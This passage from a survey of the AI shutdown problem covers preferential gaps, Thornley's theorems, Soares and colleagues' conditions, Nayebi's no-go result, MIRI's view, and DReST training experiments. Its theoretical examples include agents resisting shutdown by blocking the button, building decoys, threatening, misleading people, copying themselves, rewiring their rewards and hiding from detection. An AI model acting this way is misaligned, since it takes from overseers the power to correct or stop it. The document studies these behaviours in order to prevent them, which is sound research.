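Thornley accepts that a far-sighted developer could sometimes do better by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences, but only if some opportunities are more likely than others. The agent might instead face two equally likely situations. In one, it can reach the painting plus $10 only by first choosing the piano. In the other, it can reach the piano plus $10 only by first choosing the painting. It will miss the extra $10 half the time, whichever item it prefers. A developer who wants the preference gaps for safety could also accept the losses. Thornley was less sure whether ordinary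 training would preserve the gaps.

Another difficulty is that an agent may not care about keeping the gaps in its preferences. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because if those changed, they would later make choices that they now consider worse. Filling a gap doesn't lead to such choices. If Nora came to prefer pianos to paintings, she would choose pianos, which she doesn't object to now. Thornley called this a serious limitation and suggested training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences, but did not want to rely on that training.

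### Do the gaps survive?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general proof that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated choices. The proof uses a rule adapted from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. At each step, the agent takes the plans it now finds acceptable and rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, if it knows what choices it may face or can assign probabilities to them. Its preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

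But the rule can make an agent look as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Once Nora has taken the piano, she will refuse to swap it for the painting less $10, just as she would if she preferred the piano. After enough choices like this, her behaviour might fit a complete ranking. Petersen calls this process trammelling and argues that it never removes all the gaps. Discovering further choices causes no trammelling if they involve only options the agent already knew about. New options can cause some, but if the options fall into separate groups and the agent can compare options only within a group, it will always be free to choose among the best options from each group. However many offers Nora receives, she can still choose freely between the best deal that includes a painting and the best that includes a piano.

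New decisions can reveal that an agent's preferences still have gaps. Suppose Nora can have the painting, the painting plus $10, or the piano. She will never take the painting alone but might take either of the others, so an observer could conclude that she is indifferent between those two. The observer would then expect her always to choose the piano plus $10 over the painting plus $10, but she might choose either because her preferences have a gap there.

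Wentworth doubted that this would help with shutdown. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will go, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. Wentworth replied, in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that what an agent does after choosing its plan is what matters for safety. An agent might arbitrarily choose a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen agreed that the choice rule alone does not make an agent shutdownable, and that Thornley's proposal needs its other conditions too.

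The exchange did clarify what kind of gap would be useful. The agent should refuse to spend anything to influence whether its button is pressed, but should still spend resources on better results in either case. An agent with complete preferences can't do this in general. Suppose it would pay $5 to improve the result when the button is unpressed, but would not pay even a cent to switch from pressed to unpressed or back, with or without the improvement. If its preferences are complete and measurable in money, its refusals mean that it values the improved and unimproved results within a cent of the same pressed result. The improvement is then worth at most two cents to it, so it would not pay $5.

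Even an agent with gaps in its preferences might interfere with the button as a means to something else. Another participant imagined an agent that arranges to restart in better circumstances, then lets itself become inactive to avoid detection. The agent has no preference between being active and being inactive, but it prefers the later active state to its present one. If it is far-sighted, it will go through the inactive state to get there, just as Nora would take the piano if she knew she could swap it for the painting plus $10. Petersen pointed out that the rule still lets this agent remain inactive, but it also lets the agent carry out the scheme.

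In the 2025 version of Thornley's proposal, the agent lacks preferences only between lives of different length. Thornley expects that every option a competent agent considers in deployment will leave some chance of each possible length. If so, the agent's preferences among those options would be complete, and no one could use gaps in them to money-pump it.

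## Theorems about shutdown and corrigibility

Gaps in an agent's preferences might be useful because an agent without them will rarely be neutral about its own shutdown. Several theorems make this difficulty precise, the earliest for expected utility maximizers and later ones for agents that need not have a utility function.

### Combining two goals

Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. One describes the agent's ordinary goal, possibly with mistakes, and the other rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function that meets five conditions:

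1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes its ordinary goal.

The researchers wanted a small, formal example of the wider problem of correcting an agent that might resist. They did not expect anyone to attach literal buttons to agents.

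An obvious design has the agent maximize its ordinary utility function if nobody presses the shutdown button and a shutdown utility function if somebody does. The programmers then have to decide how much utility the agent gets for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will use resources to prevent a press if this amount is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

Suppose running normally is worth 10 to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. At a cost of 1 to its ordinary goal, the agent can reduce this chance to 5% or raise it to 95%. If shutting down is worth *s*, its options are worth

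Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*s* = 5 + 0.5*s*

Prevent a press: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05*s* = 8.55 + 0.05*s*

Cause a press: 0.05 × 9 + 0.95*s* = 0.45 + 0.95*s*

The agent will prevent a press if *s* is below about 7.9 and cause one if *s* is above about 10.1. In between, it leaves the button alone. But if the penalty for interfering is only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.8 and 10.01, and if there is no penalty, *s* must be exactly 10.

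Setting *s* too high can be dangerous, because an agent that wants to shut down but can't reach its button might do something terrible to get the programmers to press it.

Even a perfect choice of *s* can become wrong later. After a stroke of luck, running is worth more to the agent than shutting down, and after a setback it is worth less. A method called utility indifference adjusts the value of shutdown automatically, but it has problems of its own. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* also shows that robust indifference conflicts with another attractive condition, "sane pure bets", which governs choices between actions that make shutdown equally likely.

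The fourth and fifth conditions also conflict. An agent that does exactly what is best for its ordinary goal until someone presses the button won't spend even a second making its successors obey shutdown commands. But an agent that ensured obedience no matter what it took might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. The five conditions don't specify how much time and resources the agent should spend on this, so the designer has to decide.

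### Thornley's First Theorem

Thornley narrowed the problem to designing an agent that is both shutdownable and useful, leaving out successors and the repair of broken buttons. The theorems about this narrower problem cover a wider class of agents because they do not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can do one of three things, which Thornley calls Prevent, Leave and Cause. A press is least likely if the agent chooses Prevent and most likely if it chooses Cause. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. The agent's choice affects only the probability of a press and does not use up any resources. The theorem has six premises:

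- Option Set Independence: whether the agent prefers one lottery to another does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step in each case, and uses these predictions to work out what its present actions would lead to.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, the agent is indifferent between them.
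- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it does not mind if some probability moves from one to the other.
- Transitivity, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with a correspondingly lower chance of Y, to a lower chance of X.

Thornley also assumes that the agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available action. By the theorem, an agent that prefers running to shutting down will then reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers shutting down will reliably choose Cause.

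An expected utility maximizer that looks ahead and assigns no utility to the attempt itself meets all six premises. Suppose it assigns utility 10 to running and 2 to shutting down.

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.05 | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 |
| Cause | 0.95 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4 |

The agent chooses Prevent. The general proof reaches the same conclusion without using any utilities:

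1. After a press, the agent's future is the same whichever action it chose, apart from the fact that it chose that action. It doesn't care about that fact, so it is indifferent between shutting down after Prevent, after Leave and after Cause. It is likewise indifferent between the three ways of continuing to run.
2. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers running to shutting down after one of the actions, it has the same preference after the other two.
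3. Leave gives the agent a 50% chance of running. By Better Chances, the agent would prefer a lottery with the same two results but a 95% chance of running.
4. By step 1 and the premise about shifted lotteries, the agent is indifferent between that improved lottery and the one that Prevent offers. By Transitivity, it prefers what Prevent offers to what Leave offers. The same reasoning shows that Prevent beats Cause.
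5. By Backward Induction, the agent knows that its actions lead to these lotteries, so it chooses Prevent.

If the agent prefers shutting down, the same steps lead to Cause. Option Set Independence makes it possible to compare lotteries in the proof without considering what else the agent could have chosen.

Even a slight preference for running is enough for the agent to choose Prevent. If shutting down is worth *s* and the chance of a press is *p*, an action is worth 10 − (10 − *s*)*p*. When *s* is 9.99, Prevent is worth 9.9995 and Leave is worth 9.995, so the agent chooses Prevent. The chance of a press stops mattering only when *s* is exactly 10. An agent with complete preferences has no other way to be neutral, because without an exact tie it must prefer either running or shutting down. Even with a tie, it has no reason to choose Leave over the other two actions unless they have some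 other disadvantage.

The six premises of Thornley's theorem do not include completeness. An agent with a preferential gap between running and shutting down prefers neither, so the theorem does not predict that it will interfere with shutdown. Thornley's own proposal for shutdownable agents relies on such gaps.

Most of the premises are hard to give up. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead, and Thornley regards Better Chances as necessary for minimally sensible choices under uncertainty. Developers might be able to train useful agents that violate Transitivity or the premise about shifted lotteries, but it is not clear how this would stop the agents from interfering with the shutdown button. Option Set Independence is a better candidate for rejection, since utility indifference violates it by changing the value of shutdown to match the agent's other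 prospects.

### Discrimination and patience

The First Theorem doesn't establish how often an agent will have a preference between running and shutting down, or whether it would interfere if doing so required a sacrifice. Thornley's other two theorems address these questions.

The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between X and Y, then it ranks anything better than X above Y and anything worse than X below Y. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be exactly indifferent between X and Y, and any improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

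Thornley applies this to an agent whose job is to discover facts. It may have a short life or a long one, and may discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length of its life is the same. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to the long life with 2, and a long life with 3 facts to the short life with 3. Each of the 6 short lives can therefore tie with at most one of the 6 long lives, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs.

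A more discriminating agent has proportionally fewer ties. If it can discover anywhere from 0 to 100 facts, at most 101 of the 10,201 pairs are ties, or about 1%. Real agents can be useful without such tidy preferences, and the theorem does not determine which of these pairs an agent will face. But an agent that distinguishes finely between lives of the same length will also have many preferences between lives of different lengths. The First Theorem implies that it will act on those preferences when it can influence the button without giving anything up.

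Interfering with a button usually takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its goals. The Third Theorem therefore concerns what sacrifices an agent would accept in order to interfere. It represents a trajectory by how much the agent achieves at each step, and assumes that the agent cares only about these amounts and when the button is pressed. It also assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness.

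Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down immediately and spending one more step discovering nothing. The first preference takes very little patience, since valuing a fact at the next step half as much as a fact now is enough. The agent would then rather discover nothing at the first step, discover 101 facts at the second and shut down at the third than discover 50 facts at the first and shut down at the second. It would give up 50 facts to delay its shutdown by one step, and a perfectly patient agent would give up 100.

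The general proof compares a trajectory in which the agent keeps running with one that is identical until someone presses the button. Suppose the agent likes running at least as much as shutting down. Because it is patient, it would like running even more if a small early loss came with a large enough later gain, so it would accept that loss to avoid the press. If it instead likes shutting down at least as much as running, it prefers shutting down to a version of running with a small early gain and a large later loss, so it would give up that gain to bring about the press. Completeness implies that the agent has at least one of these two preferences. Exact indifference no longer helps, because an indifferent agent has both, and both conclusions follow.

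These are preferences between trajectories, and an agent can act on them only if it finds a way to influence the button without sacrificing more than it is willing to. Training the agent to be impatient would reduce how much it is willing to sacrifice. But it would also make the agent less useful, and the developers would still have to ensure that interfering with the button always required a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept.

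### Training an aversion to interference

Developers might instead train an agent to dislike interfering with its button, so that it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. In the earlier example, where Prevent was worth 9.6 and Leave was worth 6, an aversion worth 4 would be enough to make the agent choose Leave.

But suppose the agent discovers an opportunity that makes running worth 20. Leave is now worth 11 and Prevent is worth 15.1, which is 19.1 minus 4 for the aversion. The agent will interfere, even though the aversion worked throughout training. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to measure how strong such an aversion is.

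It may also be too narrow. Developers could punish an agent for blocking access to its shutdown button, but the agent might build a decoy button, make threats, mislead people about its behaviour or create copies of itself that ignore the button. If developers trained against each method separately, the agent might learn a list of forbidden acts instead of a general aversion. The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would then be willing to spend resources looking for a method not on the list.

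Soares and colleagues had a similar objection to adding penalties for deception and manipulation. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element. They thought a good design would never give the agent an incentive to deceive or manipulate.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent could violate the premise for a more ordinary reason. On walks, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cared about people's wishes would similarly distinguish between honouring and resisting a request to shut down. It might also treat the request as evidence that continuing to run would be a mistake. Thornley's doubts about training a specific aversion matter only if agents otherwise care little about what people want, and Thorstad thinks that assumption needs a separate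 argument. It may be difficult to create agents that always do what we want, but it doesn't follow that they would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

This objection does not affect the proof, but it makes the premise less plausible for some agents. Respect for people's wishes would still have to be strong enough to outweigh whatever the agent hoped to gain. Thorstad's example also begins after someone has made a request, but an agent could interfere earlier, for instance by hiding behaviour that would lead people to make one.

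### Nayebi's no-go proposition

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presents an impossibility result for agents that maximize a single stream of rewards. At each step the agent receives a number, and it maximizes the sum of these numbers, giving less weight to later ones. The result concerns environments with three features:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which its reward is 0 forever.
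- It can rewire its reward, fixing it permanently at more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward.

The proposition is that no reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions throughout this class of environments.

For example, suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1, the rewired reward is 3, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before. The agent can get at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 without rewiring, but it gets 30 if it rewires at once. It will therefore rewire instead of doing its job, which violates the fifth condition. This part of the proof fails if the agent can't rewire its reward. It also fails if the agent judges the future by its present goal, since a reward signal stuck at 3 would do nothing for that goal.

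The part about shutdown does not need the rewiring action. In a catastrophic state every action has a positive reward, so an agent that knows it is in such a state gains by acting once more before switching itself off. But this depends on the designers assigning positive rewards in exactly the situations where people would most want the agent to stop. The proof also involves no human pressing a button. It shows that the agent won't choose to switch itself off, much as Soares and colleagues showed that an agent will resist shutdown if the reward for shutting down is too low.

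In the last part of the proof, Nayebi adds a resource that the agent can reach only by going through a catastrophic state. The resource gives half the rewired reward, or 1.5 in the example, which is more than anything else the agent could get legitimately. Any reward above 1 would work, so this part doesn't need rewiring either. In fact, it works only if the agent can't rewire, because otherwise the agent could get 3 per step without going through the catastrophic state.

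Without the rewiring action, the proposition shows that an agent with badly chosen rewards may refuse to switch off and may cause a catastrophe to increase its reward. This is a serious problem, but it does not rule out every design based on a single number. Nayebi's own design also adds up weighted scores, with weights that put safety goals first.

### Is corrigibility unnatural?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and two of his co-authors worked, draws the much broader conclusion that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with the kind of thinking that makes an agent capable. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces MIRI's argument.

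Part of MIRI's argument is that an AI with the goal of making as many titanium cubes as possible will resist changes to that goal, because more cubes will be made if it keeps it. MIRI also argues that a capable planner finds unexpected ways around obstacles, including programmers' safeguards when they get in its way. MIRI therefore expects that training an AI to be resourceful will also make it better at escaping control.

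MIRI's researchers also cite their experience with toy models like the one with two utility functions, where each repair led to a new problem. One repair makes the AI act as if nobody could ever press the button, which gives it an incentive to get people to press it after every setback.

MIRI held workshops on the corrigibility problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody found a good solution. Its researchers reason that if there were a natural way for a mind to accept correction, a simple version of it should show up in simple models. They expect real-world complications to make the problem harder. They conclude that trying to build an AI that is both very capable and very corrigible will probably damage at least one of these qualities.

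This is an inductive argument, and MIRI acknowledges that researchers have not exhausted the possibilities. Researchers have proved that particular ways of combining utility functions fail and that agents meeting particular lists of premises will interfere with their shutdown buttons, but they have not proved that every capable planner meets those premises or that no corrigible design exists.

*Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* gives MIRI's view some mathematical support. It leaves out the condition about successors and finds a utility function that meets the remaining formal requirements. The function gives the agent 1 for taking a designated first action and then following the shutdown goal if the button is pressed or the ordinary goal if it isn't, and 0 for anything else. Any other solution leads to the same behaviour. Like the function that made the twitching robot a utility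 maximizer, this one rewards the agent for doing what the designer has already specified, so it offers little insight into how a capable agent could come to accept correction.

How much we can learn from the failed attempts depends on how widely people have searched. In most of the attempts MIRI describes, researchers tried to combine two utility functions inside an expected utility maximizer. Soares and colleagues thought the eventual account of corrigible reasoning would probably look nothing like this, and that further progress might require abandoning utility maximization.

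In the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one critic argues that assuming expected utility makes the toy problem hard or even unsolvable, and that the assumption describes humans, companies, animals and language models poorly. A defender replies that expected utility is still the best theory available, and that nobody throws out Newton's predictions because his theory of gravity is not exact. Another participant answers that we know when Newton's theory stops being accurate, but there are no simple rules for when an intelligent agent will behave like a utility maximizer.

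Another critic complains that MIRI's supporters treat a language model's resistance to correction as evidence for their view, but dismiss models that are easy to correct as not intelligent enough to matter. MIRI's prediction is mainly about AI that is smarter than people, so current models can't settle it. But anyone who counts a model's resistance as evidence for the prediction should also count its cooperation as evidence against it.

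### Which premises could a design deny?

The theorems are more useful to a designer than the general claim because each one states the conditions an agent would have to violate to avoid its conclusion. The table gives the main candidates.

| Result | Premises | What a design could deny |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues on combining two goals | The agent maximizes expected utility, and the value of shutting down is too low or too high | The imbalance, by adjusting the value of shutdown as prospects change, or utility maximization itself |
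| *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* | Weak indifference to shutdown, and sane pure bets | Either condition |
| Thornley's First Theorem | Transitivity, Better Chances, Backward Induction, Option Set Independence, and the two indifference premises, about attempts to influence the button and about shifted lotteries | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation or Option Set Independence; a preferential gap between running and shutting down also avoids the result |
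| Thornley's Second Theorem | Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness | Completeness, or Option Set Independence |
| Thornley's Third Theorem | Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness, patience, and concern only for achievement at each step and the time of a press | Completeness, Option Set Independence, or some patience at the price of usefulness |
| Nayebi's no-go proposition | The agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, can switch itself off for a reward of 0, can rewire its rewards, and gets positive rewards in catastrophes | The ability or incentive to rewire, and the positive rewards for catastrophes |

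## Dropping completeness: agents neutral about when they are shut down

Thornley's theorems about shutdown leave room for an agent with a preferential gap between running and shutting down. Thornley proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two lives of different length. The condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- Among trajectories of the same length, the agent prefers some to others.
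- Between trajectories of different lengths, it never has a preference.

"Preference" here means a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time it had to choose between the two. If it would sometimes choose each, it has no preference, even if it would choose X 60% of the time. Engineers can therefore test for preferences by watching what an agent chooses.

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. Under POST, it prefers a short life with five paperclips to a short life with four, but has no preference between a short life with five and a long life with a million. Ordinary preferential gaps close if one option becomes much better or much worse, but POST requires the gap between a short life and a long one to remain however many paperclips either life contains.

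It would be bad if such an agent obeyed a shutdown command only half the time. Thornley answers that agents in the real world never choose between lives of definite length. Disabling an off-switch might raise the chance of a long life from 1% to 99%, but a competent agent would still give each length some probability whatever it did, because no evidence could change its mind about a length it had given zero probability. Each option is therefore a lottery over lives of different lengths, and Thornley's argument is about what POST implies for choices between such lotteries.

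### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give some chance to exactly the same lengths. The first step of the argument is that a POST agent will have preferences only between same-length lotteries. This is easy to show for lotteries that have no lengths in common, if we assume that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

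Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder. We might expect a money-making agent to prefer a short life with $3 for certain to a lottery that yields either a short life with $2 or a long life with $5. But consider six options whose results depend on which of three equally likely events occurs:

| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short, $3 | Short, $3 | Short, $3 |
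| B | Short, $2 | Short, $2 | Long, $5 |
| C | Short, $1 | Long, $4 | Long, $4 |
| D | Long, $3 | Long, $3 | Long, $3 |
| E | Short, $5 | Long, $2 | Long, $2 |
| F | Short, $4 | Short, $4 | Long, $1 |

Option A is better than B in the first two events, and the agent has no preference between their results in the third. The same is true of B and C, and so on down to F and A. An agent that preferred A to B on these grounds would have circular preferences. Adding more events produces similar circles in which each option is better than the next in 99% of cases, or any other share short of 100%. Thornley argues that a competent agent will have no preference between any lotteries of this kind, because it would be arbitrary to lack a preference in such clear cases but have one in others.

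The next step is a condition that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy: if an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it will not give up anything to make some of them more likely than others. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours on it. You won't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. Ordinary training should encourage the same habit, because if a coffee-fetching robot has no preference between two identical cups, its user will not want it to bribe the barista for one of them.

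These two steps imply a condition that Thornley calls Neutrality. Given two same-length lotteries, the agent always chooses the first if, for each length of life, it yields something at least as good as the second does, and something better for at least one length. The probabilities of the different lengths make no difference.

For example, suppose that people want to shut an agent down, and that resisting would use up resources worth 1 unit to it.

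| Option | Value of a short life | Value of a long life | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Resist | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

An expected utility maximizer resists, because resisting is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 and complying is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. A neutral agent complies, because complying is better whether its life is short (2 instead of 1) or long (10 instead of 9).

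### Neutrality+

Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better in a short life and another is better in a long one. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or make an investment that pays $3 later if the agent is still running. An agent that chose at random in such cases would be a poor investor. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For any two same-length lotteries X and Y, the agent chooses X if

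Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where the sums run over the possible lengths *l*, X_l is what X yields if the agent's life has length *l*, and u_l is the agent's utility function for lives of that length. An expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the chance of that length under the option in question. The neutral agent leaves these chances out. In the shutdown example, complying scores 2 + 10 = 12 and resisting scores 1 + 9 = 10. In the investment example, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

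The derivation assumes that the agent obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms when all the possible lives have the same length. This gives it a utility function for each length, but no common scale. Developers can set the scale through training. For example, they can make the agent indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either a short life with $1 or a long life with nothing, and the other gives either a short life with nothing or a long life with $1. A dollar then counts equally in both lives. If developers instead make a dollar count half as much in a short life, the agent will act as if short lives were half as likely.

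The proof also uses Transitivity and a version of the premise about indifference-shifted lotteries from Thornley's First Theorem. For the investment example, it runs as follows:

1. Imagine a coin toss between a short life with nothing and a long life with $2.50. Investing yields as much in a short life and more in a long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers investing to the coin toss.
2. On the common scale, the agent doesn't mind if $1.20 moves from the long life to the short one, because the coin makes them equally likely. It is therefore indifferent between this coin toss and another between a short life with $1.20 and a long life with $1.30.
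3. The new coin toss beats taking the dollar in both lives, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar.

The actual chances of early or late shutdown don't affect the agent's choices, because Neutrality lets us compare each option with a coin toss whatever those chances are. The agent therefore acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. It doesn't have to believe this, so its developers don't need to deceive it.

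### When resistance pays

Thornley's conclusion that neutral agents will not resist shutdown also depends on the premise that resisting always leaves the agent worse off for some length of life and better off for none. Resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals, so Thornley expects the premise to hold in almost all situations. The exceptions are cases where resistance is a by-product of something else or goes together with good news.

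An agent might, for instance, build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that site is the most convenient. It would have built elsewhere if the site had been less convenient, and it is not trying to protect the button's position. Several independent off-switches should be enough to deal with such accidents.

The second kind of exception is more awkward. Suppose complying yields 1 in a short life and 3 in a long one, while resisting yields 0 in a short life and 10 in a long one. If the agent resisted and survived, it would conclude that it was powerful and could therefore achieve more, even though resisting itself doesn't make it more productive. Neutrality doesn't settle this case, but under Neutrality+ with equal weights the agent resists, because the payoffs for resisting total 10 and those for complying total 4.

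Thornley expects the agent to resist shutdown only feebly. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be evidence of even greater power, and a feeble attempt leaves more resources for other things. In Thornley's version of the example, the agent's best option raises its chance of a long life from 0.1 to just 0.1001. Surviving after complying would also be good news, since it would suggest that people intend to let the agent carry on. These are reasonable guesses about what an agent would believe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are right.

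An agent can also raise the average value of its long lives by changing which situations lead to them, a problem that Soares and colleagues called "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss decides whether business will be good or bad. If it is bad, the agent will have a long life and make $2. If it is good, people will probably shut the agent down early, after it has made $2, but it has a 20% chance of a long life in which it makes $5. Its long lives are worth $2.50 on average. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if business is good, raising its chance of a long life in that case from 20% to 80%. Its long lives would then be worth $3.33 on average, and its short lives would still be worth $2.

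Neutrality+ requires the agent to build the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. If the agent waits until it knows how good business will be, it no longer has a reason to pay for resistance. Thornley expects that such advance commitments will usually cost enough to deter agents. When they don't, the agent will choose the cheapest method, which people will probably be able to see.

For similar reasons, neutral agents violate the independence axiom, which exposes them to money pumps even if nobody can exploit the gaps in their preferences. An agent might change its preferences to protect itself, and might then start resisting shutdown. Thornley acknowledges this concern, but expects such changes to be difficult, resource-intensive and, again, likely to be visible.

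POST does not guarantee that an agent's helpers will also be neutral about when they are shut down. If a helper would let the agent get more done however long the agent runs, the agent has a reason to build it, even if the helper might resist shutdown. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an agent to make a helper is to copy itself, and its copies will be neutral too. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would have to train it somehow, and would then face an alignment problem of its own. This argument is less reassuring if the agent can get a ready-made model from someone else.

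### Training with DReST

Developers who try to train an agent not to resist shutdown have to distinguish resistance, such as manipulating users into leaving the agent switched on, from acceptable behaviour, such as pleasing them with good work. The length of a trajectory is much easier to observe than resistance, so developers can reward POST more accurately. Thornley regards POST as a third line of defence in case training an agent to do what people want and training it to dislike resisting shutdown both fail.

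Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for this purpose, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same short game many times, collecting coins and choosing how long each round lasts. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns it a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the current round's length, and *k* is the number of lengths available. Dividing by *m*, the most the agent could collect in a round of that length, makes collecting the maximum in a short round worth as much as collecting the maximum in a long one. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen this length with how often it would have chosen it under an even split, so lengths chosen more often than that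 earn less.

Suppose there are two rounds and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects all the coins it can. Its reward is 1 in the first round. In the second, it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats the same length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the long round gets a total reward of 1.95, and one that chooses between the lengths with equal probability in each round gets 2.00 on average.

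But an agent that remembered the first round could switch every time and get 2.05. It would earn the highest reward without choosing at random, so it wouldn't learn the lack of preference that POST requires. The researchers therefore make all the rounds look the same and give the agent no memory of earlier ones. The agent then has to follow the same policy in every round and can vary the length only by randomizing. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under these conditions chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible for that length.

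With DReST, the agent itself randomizes, and the purpose is to change its preferences, whereas in a random dictatorship the designer draws lots and voters keep their ordinary preferences. Most of DReST's randomness also happens during training. A neutral agent that can either comply or give something up to resist should comply every time.

The exact odds also matter less for such an agent than for a random dictatorship, which treats voters equally only if each has the same chance of being dictator. An agent that chooses the long life 80% of the time still has no preference in Thornley's sense. If it spent resources to raise that chance further, it would be like someone who decides between two options by tossing a biased coin and then pays to bias the coin more, when they could simply have picked the option they wanted.

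### Experiments in gridworlds

The first experiments used gridworlds, which are small mazes of square cells. In the main gridworld, a round lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short round and a coin worth 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, each for 131,072 rounds.

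The researchers gave each agent two scores. The usefulness score is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The neutrality score measures how random its choice of length is, using Shannon entropy:

−Σ p_l log₂ p_l

where p_l is the chance that the agent chooses length *l*. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

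These agents only had to learn a single maze. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many mazes, then tested the networks on new ones.

| Experiment | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single maze | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Single maze | DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| New mazes, PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
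| New mazes, PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New mazes, A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| New mazes, A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DReST made the agents much more neutral. It also made them more useful on new mazes, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training mazes, so the researchers suggest that acting more randomly kept the DReST agents from relying too much on details of those mazes. The agents learned about as quickly with DReST as with the ordinary reward, even though DReST repeats each maze many times.

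Developers of more advanced agents may not know *m*, the most an agent could achieve in a life of a given length. Thornley and colleagues tested whether this matters by leaving out the division by *m* and making one coin more valuable than the other. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much. With two possible lengths, a score of 0.5 means the agent chooses one about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. A rough estimate of *m* may therefore be good enough.

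### Experiments with language models

In the latest version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered a better and a worse short trajectory and a better and a worse long one. They then tested the models on 500 questions about kinds of task absent from training. Both models now chose a long trajectory about half the time and almost never chose the worse trajectory of either length.

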